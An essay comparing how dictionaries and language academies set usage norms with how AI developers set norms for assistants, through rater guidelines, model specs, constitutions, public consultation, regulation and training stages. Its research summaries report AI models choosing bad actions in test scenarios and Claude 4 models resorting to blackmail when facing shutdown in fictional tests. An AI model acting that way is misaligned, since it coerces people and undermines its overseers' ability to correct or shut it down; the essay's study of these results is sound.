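An editor can't decide which form to recommend just by counting how people write, even if all the counted text was written by humans. The Danish Language Council withdrew the spelling *linie* even though most Danes used it. Dictionaries have always depended on someone with the standing to make such decisions. Language models do too, but it is harder to find out who makes the decisions for them.

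### Academies, councils and publishers

Tarp and Gouws (2008), in *A Lexicographic Approach to Language Policy and Recommendations for Future Dictionaries*, sort language policies by what they cover. National policies, usually set by an academy or a language board, cover spelling and inflection, sometimes pronunciation, and in some communities word choice. Tarp and Gouws knew of none that prescribed style. Companies, ministries and universities have policies for their own writing, and these policies mostly regulate style. Specialists standardise the terms of their field.

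A developer's rules for its assistant resemble a company's house style, since they cover tone, length and formatting. But a house style normally binds only the people who write for the company, while an assistant such as ChatGPT talks to hundreds of millions of people, which is more than the number who speak most languages. A company's policy now reaches as many people as a national language policy, and it regulates aspects of language that national bodies left alone.

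The Académie française dates from 1635 and its Spanish counterpart, the Real Academia Española, from 1713. Both elect their own new members. Their dictionaries are very influential in schools and publishing, but novelists can legally ignore them. A state language council can have stronger powers, as Denmark's does over pupils and government employees.

Official rulings on a language can allow more than one form. The Afrikaans Language Commission accepts five ways of writing "Cape Town station", from *Kaapstadstasie* to *Kaapstad Stasie*. Its official word list also has a separate section for colloquial words, which the Commission records but does not approve. A body that prescribes usage can therefore also describe it, if it keeps the two lists separate.

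A commercial publisher has no official power, and its customers can reject its decisions, as *The New York Times* did when it kept using the 1934 *Webster's*. But Tarp and Gouws observe that the average user treats the dictionary itself as the authority, whoever produces it, so the lack of official power matters less in practice than it seems.

### The Usage Panel

James Parton, the publisher of the magazine *American Heritage*, tried to buy the Merriam company so he could undo the changes made in *Webster's Third*. When that failed, he arranged for the publisher Houghton Mifflin to produce a rival, *The American Heritage Dictionary*, which appeared in 1969.

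Its Usage Panel began with 105 prominent writers and speakers, whom the publisher had chosen for their conservative views on language. The panel later grew to nearly 200 and came to include novelists, journalists and linguists. Its last chair was the psychologist Steven Pinker. Members voted regularly on disputed usages, and the editors wrote notes for the relevant entries, often giving the percentage of members who accepted a usage and sometimes the results of earlier ballots.

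Those notes were particularly open recommendations. A reader who learned that a third of the panel accepted a construction could side with that third. The first edition also took word frequencies from a million-word corpus compiled at Brown University, so the dictionary's makers could keep data on how Americans wrote separate from the panel's votes on how they ought to write.

The weak point was that the voters were chosen for their conservatism, so the percentages were weak evidence of educated opinion in general. The first editor, William Morris, also often substituted his own judgment for the panel's.

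Houghton Mifflin dissolved the panel, which depended on its dictionary business, on 1 February 2018, citing falling demand for printed dictionaries. Nobody had shown that the panel's judgments were wrong or that readers no longer wanted them.

### Where a model's norms come from

An assistant's norms have more sources than a dictionary's, and outsiders can see only some of them.

| Source | What it decides | Who can see it | Who can contest it |
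|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Which of two answers is better | The developer, unless it releases the ratings | In practice, the developer |
| Guideline writers | What raters should count as better | Raters and the developer, unless it publishes the guidelines | Raters can object, but the developer decides |
| Developers' published documents | How the assistant should behave | Everyone | Everyone can object, but the developer decides |
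| Public consultations | Which changes the participants would like | Participants, and others if the developer publishes the results | Participants, within the questions they get |
| Academies | Which forms are correct | Everyone | Speakers, by writing otherwise |
| Governments | What companies may offer or sell | Everyone, where the rules are public | Voters and courts, where they have the power |

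### What "good" means to a rater

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, offer a way to compare the first two rows. They observe that nearly everyone agrees a model should be "aligned" with human values, partly because agreeing to it commits nobody to anything. To turn alignment into a question that a rater can answer, developers have to make two decisions. They choose which qualities to ask about, and may ask simply which answer is better or name qualities such as honesty. They also choose whether to define those qualities or leave them to the rater, a distinction the paper takes from the annotation experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

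| | The developer defines the quality | The rater decides what it means |
|---|---|---|
| A general quality, such as "better" | OpenAI's work on summaries, which asked which was best and described a good one | Public votes between two chatbots: one is better, a tie, or both are bad |
| Named qualities | Google's LaMDA chatbot, with "safety" based on Google's own principles | Anthropic's early ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness |

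The guidelines for one OpenAI project on summarising books included the rule "Present tense should be preferred", which made a grammatical preference part of the test of quality. Someone reading only the finished summaries couldn't tell whether their present tense came from a guideline, the raters' taste or the way people usually summarise books.

If the developer leaves the word undefined, the raters decide what it means, though this looks more modest than imposing a definition. Kirk and colleagues point out that the raters are often a small group of American contract workers or a crowd of interested internet users, and that some widely used datasets made no provision for who the raters were. They warn that such influence could be "even more dangerous when disguised" as openness to everyone's views. The Usage Panel also left its members to decide what "acceptable" meant, but its members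 were well known.

Developers have not always known whether they were describing people's judgments or prescribing a standard. Kirk and colleagues found that an early OpenAI paper called the evaluation of summaries subjective and, on the same page, discussed disagreement among raters as "noise". Röttger and colleagues advise against this middle ground between the two approaches.

Some terms don't need a definition. Kirk and colleagues quote a Polish dictionary of 1745 whose entry for *horse* is that everyone can see what a horse is. Raters can likewise judge the length of an answer without a definition. The raters who marked down African American English showed that "good English" is not self-evident in this way, though it may seem so to the people who write guidelines.

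Since 2023, practice has mostly moved towards defining the norms. Kirk and colleagues classed the principles in Anthropic's first constitution as naming qualities but leaving them largely undefined, because one principle asked a model to find "harmful, unethical, or socially biased" content without explaining those words. The January 2026 constitution explains much more. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany credits it with defined terms, many examples and ranked priorities, though he notes that much of it consists of broad principles.

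A model now does much of the interpreting that Kirk and colleagues worried about leaving to contract workers. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution both to generate training data and to rank responses. The model also has its own values from pretraining, as the tests of reward models found.

Open-ended judgments still matter, and many now come from users. Their complaints about taste can become rules about particular phrases. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attribute an update on 3 March 2026 to user feedback about tone and conversational flow. Another update, on 16 March, reduced "teaser-style phrasing", including "You'll never believe…".

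### What developers publish

OpenAI's Model Spec is the fullest published set of rules for an assistant's language. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives every rule a level of authority, which determines who can override it. "Root" rules hold in every conversation. An explicit request overrides a user-level rule, and context alone can override a guideline.

| Subject | Rule | Level |
|---|---|---|
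| Slurs | Never aim them at a protected group; discussion in an educational or critical context is allowed | Root |
| Contested terms | On sensitive topics, avoid "subjective terms" except in quotations or with a source | User |
| Tone | Professional, like a colleague and not a close friend | Guideline |
| Correctness | Use "correct spelling, grammar, and punctuation" | Guideline |
| Accents in speech | Use any accent on request, without exaggerating it | User |

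In the dictionary's terms, a root rule is prescription. A guideline is closer to recommendation because users can get a different form, although they aren't given the evidence for the advised one. For example, a user who opens with "yooooooooo" should get "Yo! What's up?" in reply without having to ask for informal English.

The rule on slurs depends on the distinction between use and mention, which the blocklists for training text did not make. One of OpenAI's examples asks for a piece of propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", together with an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer quotes a line, identifies it as antisemitic propaganda and explains what is wrong with it. OpenAI rejects an answer that quotes the same line and notes only that the slogan was once common. Many lexicographers would ask less of themselves, because a citation needs only a date and a source,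 while the assistant must also supply the usage label.

OpenAI doesn't define "correct" spelling in that rule, so the rule doesn't settle whether a user in Leeds should get *grey* or *gray*. But the rule is a guideline, and OpenAI allows localisation to change guidelines, though not the rules above them. It could therefore give British users British spelling.

OpenAI treats accents differently from informality. In voice conversations, the assistant shouldn't change how it speaks unless the user explicitly asks. In OpenAI's example, the assistant shouldn't answer a question about Mount Everest in a Nepalese accent. If the user then requests one, only the sound should change, so adding "Yes, my friend!" is a violation. This rule is probably right for speech, where uninvited imitation easily becomes mockery. But speakers of a less common variety have to ask for a reply in their own variety,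 which speakers of the default get automatically.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. A December 2025 update added principles for teenagers, and an update on 18 August 2026 covered false premises and describing a model's limits, among other things. OpenAI's summaries of these updates list no change to the rules on slurs, contested terms or accents.

OpenAI's staff write the rules for its models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a process in which anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from several departments gives final approval. It also calls the Spec descriptive "in many ways", but adds that the Spec is a target, usually no more than three months ahead of the models' current behaviour. Here "descriptive" refers to how OpenAI's own models behave, not to how the public speaks.

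Anthropic's constitution covers the character of its Claude models as a whole. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Besides Anthropic staff, the list of authors includes "several Claude models". Models trained on earlier norms therefore helped write the norms for later models, and other models then apply those norms when they rank answers. Anthropic's staff remain the lead authors, but it would be hard to tell from the text who contributed to which sentences.

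Anthropic has also used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to guide how Claude handles contested terms. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had rewritten Claude's prompt to ask for neutral terminology and no unsolicited political opinions, and had trained the model not to imply that one ideology is superior. In Anthropic's own test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent for even-handedness.

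"Neutral terminology" is harder to apply than it looks. Americans who oppose the tax on inheritances often call it the "death tax", while its defenders usually use its legal name, the "estate tax". A lexicographer can establish who uses which term, but deciding whether the legal name is therefore neutral takes a further judgment, which people who prefer the other term may not accept. An assistant can reduce the problem by mentioning both names and saying who uses them, but it still has to choose a term for the rest of its answer.

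### Asking the public

Developers have invited outsiders to help write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them, then trained a model on the result. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. In February 2025 OpenAI described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and acknowledged that the studies didn't yet represent a broad range of views. That September it updated its Model Spec with changes from a further round of public input.

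The consultations had some effect, but the company chose the questions and the participants and decided which proposals to adopt. A random sample may also include few or no speakers of the dialect in question. Among 1,000 Americans, roughly 130 would be Black, not all of whom speak African American English, and probably none would have grown up with Singlish. If that sample voted on how an assistant should answer a Singaporean, the result would never affect most of the voters.

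Anyone can also criticise a published rule. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the February 2025 Spec rule by rule in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI has placed the text in the public domain, so a rival developer or a school could copy it and change the rules it disliked.

### An academy and two governments

The Real Academia Española has tried to get AI products to follow its norms. In November 2019 it presented LEIA, a project on the Spanish language and artificial intelligence, and signed an agreement with Telefónica, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Twitter and Facebook. The companies promised to use the academy's dictionaries, grammar and spelling rules in products such as voice assistants and chatbots, and to follow its criteria for good Spanish. The academy feared that machines would otherwise damage the unity of the language. The Spanish government later gave the project funding.

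The agreement predates ChatGPT, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was an original signatory. Such a promise is also hard to check from outside, because an assistant that uses a form the academy approves may have learned it from the academy's grammar or from newspaper articles whose editors already followed that grammar.

China's government regulates both the training data and the output of generative AI models. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public and require providers to uphold "core socialist values". When people label training data, the provider must write clear, specific and workable labeling rules, train the labelers and check samples of their work. The measures therefore require what Röttger and colleagues call prescriptive annotation.

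Under a technical document from February 2024, providers should sample a source before collecting text from it, and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful. They should then filter what they collect with keywords, classifiers and human checks, and keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025. Keyword filters can remove criticism of an idea along with the idea, as C4's blocklist did with slurs, but here the state may want to remove both.

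The United States government has used its position as a buyer to set norms for language models. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, of 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the order, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on putting the principles into contracts.

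The order applies to federal purchases, so a company can ignore it and give up the federal business. Few large developers would want to do that, and maintaining a separate model for the government costs money, so the order could influence the models everyone else uses. Anthropic announced its work on neutrality about four months after the order, though the timing doesn't prove the order was the reason.

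The exception for judgments that users can see is sensible, and close to what Bergenholtz and Gouws asked of dictionaries. The order is less convincing on neutrality. Its example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the government that issued the order opposed. A government with other opinions could keep the principle, replace the example and require quite different answers.

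### Experts, developers, the public and the state

The argument for letting experts decide is that they know things about usage that most people don't. A linguist can tell a developer that the habitual *be* follows a rule, which most voters and executives could not. The main objection is that somebody has to choose the experts and may choose them for their conclusions, as happened with Parton's dictionary. Experts can also lose touch with common usage, as the Danish Council did when it permitted only a spelling that hardly anybody used.

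Developers know the most about what their models do, can correct a mistake within weeks, and lose customers if they get the rules badly wrong. OpenAI relies on this market pressure when it lets businesses restrict their own assistants, trusting that overly restrictive ones will be less competitive. But the pressure works only if customers notice the problem and have a better alternative. Customers who want British spelling, for example, can't get it by switching if all the leading assistants prefer American spelling.

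Developers also have their own interests. OpenAI lists protecting its "license to operate" among the goals of the Spec, and Shany notes that Claude's constitution generally ranks Anthropic's interests above those of users. The companies deserve credit for publishing this, but these interests are a reason not to leave the decision to them alone.

Public authority has the best claim to legitimacy, because the people who live with a norm would help set it. Its weakness is that a majority can decide norms for a variety it doesn't use. Most English speakers have never used Nigerian Pidgin, and a vote could give their prejudices about it an authority that no single company has. On questions about a particular variety, its speakers' opinions should count for more than a general poll, even though those speakers will disagree among themselves.

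A state can impose rules on companies that would ignore a petition, and in a democracy voters can replace the government and courts can restrain it. These are advantages for questions such as whether an assistant gives worse answers to speakers of a dialect. They are much weaker for questions of vocabulary, because a government that decides which words for its own policies are neutral has a stake in the answer, and its critics may need the words it rules out.

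### Contesting a rule, and finding one

An assistant's rules are easier to dispute when they are written down. OpenAI says it publishes the Spec partly because a clear target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". A British user who gets *gray* can point to the rule about correct spelling and argue that *grey* is correct in Britain. OpenAI can then answer that American spelling is intended, or agree that it isn't and try to fix it. Researchers can also test whether a model does what its maker promised, as *SpecEval* (2025) sets out to do.

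None of this works for a norm that training has absorbed from ratings. Take the experiment in which raters chose the abstract with more of the assistants' favourite words 52.4 per cent of the time. To have a four-in-five chance of telling such a preference from an even split, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, a researcher needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.024² ≈ 3,400 ratings

and has to suspect those words in the first place. Readers may notice the resulting habit and complain about it, but no guideline contains the rule, and nobody can give the reason for it, because nobody decided on it.

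Publishing the rules has its own limits. OpenAI states that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec and that the public version may leave out details. An outsider who wins the argument about *grey* also can't enforce the result, because no higher body can overrule the company's reviewers.

By default, OpenAI wants the assistant to tell users when an instruction affects its answer, but it makes an exception for confidential instructions. If a business has told the assistant to use only metric units and a user asks for miles, it should explain that it can't give miles. In one of OpenAI's hypothetical examples, the assistant has a confidential instruction never to use the word *delve*, and a user asks whether its instructions contain that word. Answering "yes" would reveal the instruction and "no" would be a lie, so the assistant should reply that it can't help with that. The user doesn't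 learn whether the rule exists. The example isn't evidence that OpenAI itself bans the word.

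## At which stage norms should enter

Someone has to decide when in training to apply a model's norms, regardless of who sets them. Developers can choose the text before pretraining, rate answers after it, or add a step in between. Dictionary editors have argued over the related question of whether one book should both record a language and advise people how to write it.

### Readers and writers need different things

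In December 1997 a reader asked the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* about a book in which some girls *fnes*, or "giggled". The newspaper answered that the official spelling dictionary allowed three past tenses, *fnisede*, *fniste* and *fnes*, and added that the last was a detestable word. Bergenholtz (1998), in *Variantangivelser i en dansk produktionsordbog ud fra eksempler med fleksionsangivelser i Retskrivningsordbogen*, argues that a bare list of permitted forms doesn't help people like this reader. Most Danish adults already know two or three of the forms and want to know which one to write.

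Bergenholtz gives a similar example from English. The 1969 edition of *The American Heritage Dictionary* reported that 92 per cent of its Usage Panel rejected a plural verb after *either*, while a later edition reported only that a majority did. Bergenholtz finds the percentage more informative. Even if the plural were about as common as the singular, he says, someone writing a job application would avoid it, because its readers may share the panel's taste.

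Bergenholtz and Gouws later built a general argument on this difference. Someone who meets an unfamiliar form in a text needs to find it and learn its meaning, so a dictionary for readers should include rare words, obsolete words and even common misspellings. Advice about better forms is no use to these readers. A writer wants the best form for the occasion, and a learner in particular can't judge between variants, so Bergenholtz and Gouws usually favour recommending forms to writers, with labels such as "vulgar" to prevent embarrassment. A dictionary for schoolchildren and one for adults could recommend different forms on the same evidence. Bergenholtz and Gouws want separate dictionaries, which a publisher could draw from one large databank.

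A language model both reads and writes, so the argument seems to carry over:

1. Anyone who has to understand texts needs a record of every form in circulation, including the disapproved ones.
2. Anyone who has to write needs advice on which form to choose.
3. A language model does both, since it interprets a request and then writes an answer.
4. Developers can give a model norms for writing without damaging its record.
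5. So a model should learn from the full record, and norms should apply only to what it writes.

The first two premises come from Bergenholtz and Gouws, who were writing about dictionaries, and the third is hard to deny. Most of the difficulty is with the fourth premise. It is trivially true of a publisher's databank, because the databank stays the same however many dictionaries the publisher makes from it.

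### How a model differs from a databank

A model uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to store its record of usage, to read and to write. Training that changes its answers can therefore also change how it understands people. Binz and Shapira and their colleagues measured losses in predicting human behaviour, which suggests that this does happen.

However, the damage may come from how developers usually post-train rather than from post-training itself. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that current instruction training made models worse at adopting a particular point of view, varying their answers when many would be acceptable, and matching the spread of opinion in a group. Base models adopted viewpoints and matched distributions better but followed instructions poorly. Sorensen then assembled more than 40 datasets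 in which a model must infer the desired range of outputs from examples, and trained models on them. This method, Spectrum Tuning, improved both instruction-following and several kinds of variety. A range of opinions isn't the same as a range of word forms, but the result is evidence that the fourth premise can hold if developers train for it.

Dictionary entries are also independent of one another, so an editor can change the label on *ain't* without changing the entry for *whom*. But if post-training selects a character, as the persona selection model describes, training on a norm about one word can change a language model's whole manner.

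Users also have less freedom with a model than with a dictionary. They can ignore a dictionary's label, but a model has already applied its norms by the time they see the answer.

The most important difference for the argument is that an assistant has to interpret a message before it can advise anyone, whereas the person who consults a writer's dictionary has already done the reading. Even an assistant meant only for writing therefore needs the record of usage that a reader's dictionary provides. This strengthens the case for keeping disapproved forms in the training text, but it also means that developers can't separate serving readers from serving writers as neatly as a publisher can.

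### Text that is dangerous to keep

Developers remove some text for reasons unrelated to usage. A reader needs to know what *nerve agent* means, but a dictionary can define the term without explaining how to make one. The first premise covers forms and their meanings, so developers can accept it and still delete instructions for making weapons.

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) opposes erasing knowledge as a general approach to safety. He argues that biochemistry that could be misused is also useful to people with ordinary purposes, and that a model often needs expert knowledge to recognise a harmful request. The second point resembles the objection to blocklists. But a model that knows a slur can insult someone, whereas one that knows in detail how to make a pathogen could help to kill a great many people, so losing some useful biochemistry may be justified.

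Anthropic has studied a compromise in which pretraining confines such knowledge to particular modules that the developer can switch on or off. A company could then give a vetted laboratory access that the public doesn't have. Nonstandard words such as *irregardless* don't require this kind of restriction.

### Five designs

For norms of usage, developers have at least five options, and they can combine them.

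| Design | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Omit the text before pretraining | A model with less to suppress later | The form, its meaning and the reasons people object to it |
| Keep the text and label it | The form together with its standing | Accuracy wherever the labels are wrong |
| Apply norms only in post-training | The full record in the base model, and norms that are cheap to revise | Guidance in situations the training didn't cover |
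| Add documents that explain the norms between the two stages | The full record, with reasons | Some or all of the effect, if later training pulls the other way |
| Keep separate models for description and advice | An undisturbed record in one of them | A single system that understands and advises |

Most of the experiments relevant to these designs concern how an AI system should behave, not which words it should use. They can show how well a norm persists at each stage, but there is little direct evidence on whether results for a norm about deception also apply to a norm about spelling.

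### Leaving text out or adding more

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of omission. They tested whether models behave badly partly because so much of their training text describes AI systems behaving badly. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI, including science fiction about hostile machines, using a blocklist that flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. They trained two other models on the unfiltered data plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the training text, in which an AI faced a difficult choice. The AI chose well in the documents for one model and badly in those for the other.

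Tice and colleagues then gave the base models 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions each. The table shows how often each model picked the bad action. The invented documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the scenarios.

| Training text | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without AI discussion | 31% | 22% |
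| Web text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering out the bad text helped, but adding good examples helped far more, even though the model trained on them had also read everything the blocklist would have removed. Many of the added documents described an AI that considered the bad option and rejected it, a choice the model trained on filtered text had hardly seen. These documents resemble a dictionary entry that records a disapproved form and notes its status.

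The differences shrank after post-training but did not disappear. With instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. Timing made only a small difference. Adding the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of training gave a rate of 15.2 per cent after post-training, against 13.2 per cent for adding them throughout, and used about a tenth as many invented documents. Scores on a set of ordinary ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

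These were small models answering two-choice questions, and Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run for each version. A model may also pick the right answer on a test but act differently on real tasks. Still, the comparison is a good argument against relying on omission, because filtering came a distant second even under conditions that gave it a good chance of success.

### Keeping the text and labelling it

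Korbak and colleagues brought people's preferences into pretraining in 2023. One of their methods marked the text with control sequences, short codes that the model learns along with the passages they introduce. Users can then begin a prompt with the code for acceptable text. According to a comment on the forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, they also tried introducing the labelled text late in pretraining, and each doubling of the amount of labelled text added about the same benefit.

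The running example shows why a label does less harm than a filter. Casual writers used *irregardless* in 9 of 100 places and *regardless* in the other 91. Suppose a program labels each sentence "standard" or "nonstandard" and gets one in ten wrong.

| Label | *irregardless* | *regardless* | Share of *irregardless* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.9 | 81.9 | 1.1% |
| Nonstandard | 8.1 | 9.1 | 47% |
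| Both together | 9 | 91 | 9% |

If the developer deletes all text marked "nonstandard", the model learns a rate of 1.1 per cent for *irregardless*, and the remaining text doesn't show that the true figure was 9 per cent. If the developer keeps all the text and its labels, the model still writes *irregardless* at 1.1 per cent after the "standard" label, but combining the standard and nonstandard text recovers the original 9 per cent. The labelling program's mistakes then make the model's advice on standard usage worse without changing the record of what people wrote.

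Work from 2025 by Li and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues also favours keeping the text. Tice and colleagues cite both for the finding that models can end up safer if their pretraining text includes some toxic material, because they learn to represent what post-training will later teach them to avoid. Maini and colleagues rephrased such material to give it context, which is closer to a lexicographer's note than to a one-word label.

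Labels have weaknesses too. If the labelling program confuses mentioning a slur with using one, the model may learn to avoid writing essays against slurs. A label can also carry more judgement than it needs to. If a text is labelled "low quality" instead of "African American English", the model learns only somebody's opinion of the usage, not whose usage it is.

### Norms in post-training only

The reader-writer argument supports applying norms only in post-training, which also has a practical advantage. Words gain and lose acceptance over time, and developers can repeat post-training with far less computing than pretraining. Even for the small models in *Alignment Pretraining*, each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip.

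A model may behave badly in situations that its post-training did not cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where someone was about to shut them down. Almost all of the post-training for good conduct had consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the tests the model was acting on its own with software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

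If they are right, a model without a relevant norm falls back on description. That is alarming when the description comes from science fiction about computers that kill people. It is much less alarming in matters of usage, where description is sometimes exactly what we want. For example, an assistant not trained on how to answer a Scottish fisherman will do reasonably well if it answers him the way people usually do.

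### Explaining the norms between the stages

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the model's default behaviour. Before post-training, they trained it further on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Although the stories weren't about blackmail, training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Documents also worked better for teaching the constitution's contents than the same material recast as questions and answers.

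Another of their experiments suggests that giving reasons matters at least as much as the stage. They trained a model on about 10,000 answers in which the assistant behaved well in situations resembling the tests, and bad behaviour fell from 22 to 15 per cent. When the answers also explained the values behind the choice, it fell to about 3 per cent. A set of conversations in which the assistant gave thoughtful advice to a user facing a dilemma worked as well as a set of test-like situations 28 times its size. All of this training used conversations, the usual material of post-training, so explanation can help at either stage.

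Anthropic's researchers have reported similar benefits from model-spec midtraining, which teaches a model the contents of its written rules before it is trained on examples of them. Chloe Li and colleagues found that this training shaped how the model generalised from the later examples.

Results from two other groups are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to repeat the Tice experiment on a larger model, similar to o4-mini. The experiment used 230,000 of the same invented documents of each kind, followed by training in mathematics, programming and reasoning. The good and bad documents still made the expected difference on questions like those in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the two versions mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. In tests where the model acted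 on its own, all three were about equal on average. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about either kind of behaviour may make the subject more salient to a model, which would fit the findings on toxic text.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained models on documents about a charter that specifies which crew should get each job and never mentions price. They then trained them on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter's choice was no longer the cheapest, one model still followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When they replaced just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's, the figure dropped to 13 per cent, though the model described and endorsed the charter in conversation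 about as much as before.

They also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later examples. The same model followed two such rules 53 per cent of the time with the charter documents and 19 per cent without them. For a smaller model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The gain shrank when the documents described these two rules without showing anyone applying them.

Their other test is the closest to a norm of usage. They made up a dialect of Python in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or *Perhaps*. The models read documents about eight rules of the dialect, then trained on example programs that showed four of them. They got better at those four and worse at the other four. The models may have learned to treat rules missing from the examples as rules nobody follows, just as the user of a new Danish dictionary that omits *linie*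 might conclude that the word doesn't exist.

These results are less contradictory than they look because the later training differed. Anthropic's included material on good conduct, which would have reinforced the documents. OpenAI deliberately left such material out, and Baines and colleagues added examples that contradicted the documents. Explaining norms between pretraining and post-training therefore seems to help when later training agrees with the explanation, but the effect can't be relied on to last when later training omits or contradicts it. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and point out that companies may have better methods than the published ones. A developer who wants a model to treat *irregardless* sensibly should explain the norm and also show it applied, in conversations as well as letters.

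### Are late norms shallow?

Millière argues that current post-training produces only shallow norms. First, it makes the base model's capabilities harder to reach without removing them. He cites studies in which preference training mainly changed the first few tokens of sensitive answers, and others in which a little further training, even on harmless examples, brought back the old behaviour. Second, post-training teaches the model how to respond to particular kinds of request, but not how to weigh one norm against another in general. When being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm, the model follows whichever norm the wording of the request makes more prominent. People make the same mistake when they follow a rule of thumb, but they can also stop and think through the conflict.

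The first kind of shallowness is a serious fault if the hidden ability is dangerous. For usage, it is close to what the reader-writer argument supports. A model doesn't need to be incapable of writing *irregardless*. If it avoids the word in a letter but can still understand it, explain it and use it in a character's dialogue, it has kept its record of usage.

The second kind is also a problem for usage, because norms of usage often conflict. A faithful quotation may be offensive, and the correct form may sound cold in a message to a friend. The experiments on explanation partly answer Millière. Training on advice to other people changed what Claude did when it had to act itself, so post-training can teach something more general than a list of responses. Millière discusses a related method, OpenAI's deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written policies before it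 answers. This method reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals. He considers it promising but far from sufficient, because the models could still be manipulated and sometimes acted against their own stated reasoning.

Millière's argument does not show that norms should simply enter earlier. In the trading experiment, the charter came before any instruction training, and 164 later examples were enough to override it. He proposes better deliberation as the remedy, and the method he finds promising is used in post-training.

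### Translating a slur

Suppose a lawyer asks an assistant to translate a threatening letter that contains an ethnic slur. The lawyer needs a word of equal force in the second language, since a milder one would hide evidence of hatred. Translation requires both reading and writing, and Bergenholtz and Gouws left it for a separate discussion.

A model that never saw the slur in training could choose a neutral word without detecting that anything was lost. A base model trained on the full record would probably avoid this mistake, but it might translate the word without comment. Post-training can overcorrect and produce an assistant that refuses to translate the letter or softens it.

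Labelled text and explanatory documents suit this case best. Together they could teach the model how the word affects people and why translating it for a lawyer differs from shouting it at someone. The assistant could then give the equivalent word and add a short note on its force. It would still need examples of such translations in post-training, since otherwise it might explain the principle but fail to apply it.

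### Answering a speaker of a dialect

A speaker of African American English writes, "My brother be driving my car. Do I need to put him on my insurance?" The habitual *be* means that the brother drives the car regularly, which may well affect the answer. A model that reads the sentence as "my brother is driving my car right now" will answer as if the question were about a single trip.

In pretraining, leaving text out does the most harm, and filters already remove much of the text from which a model could learn the difference between describing language and prescribing it. Separate models for description and advice don't help much, because the model that gives advice must first understand the question. The assistant needs to be trained on the full record of usage, and its post-training should include questions written in many varieties of a language, with equally good answers to all of them.

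The norm for the reply can be much lighter, with standard English as the default unless the user asks for something else. Sorensen's work gives another reason not to guess what users want from who they seem to be. Grouping people by how they had judged earlier examples predicted their judgements far better than using demographic groups of the same size. A user's stated preference is therefore likely to be a better guide than their dialect.

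### Is "irregardless" a word?

Someone who asks whether *irregardless* is a word wants a fact and probably some advice. A good answer, like a dictionary entry, would say that it is a word, explain its meaning and poor reputation, and recommend *regardless* in formal writing. The user would be free to ignore that recommendation.

A base model has most of the material for this answer, but post-training has to teach it to answer questions. Raters who like a firm verdict could then reward a plain "no", which is false. Raters who dislike correcting people could reward a plain "yes", which doesn't warn the user that an employer may disapprove of the word.

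If one model described usage and another gave advice, a user who asked about *irregardless* would get only half the answer from each. The descriptive model could report how often people write the word and in what contexts, and the advisory model could say to avoid it. An assistant could give both by looking up the figures in a descriptive model or an open corpus and including them with its advice. *The Danish Internet Dictionary* did much the same when a user asked why it preferred *bevislig*.
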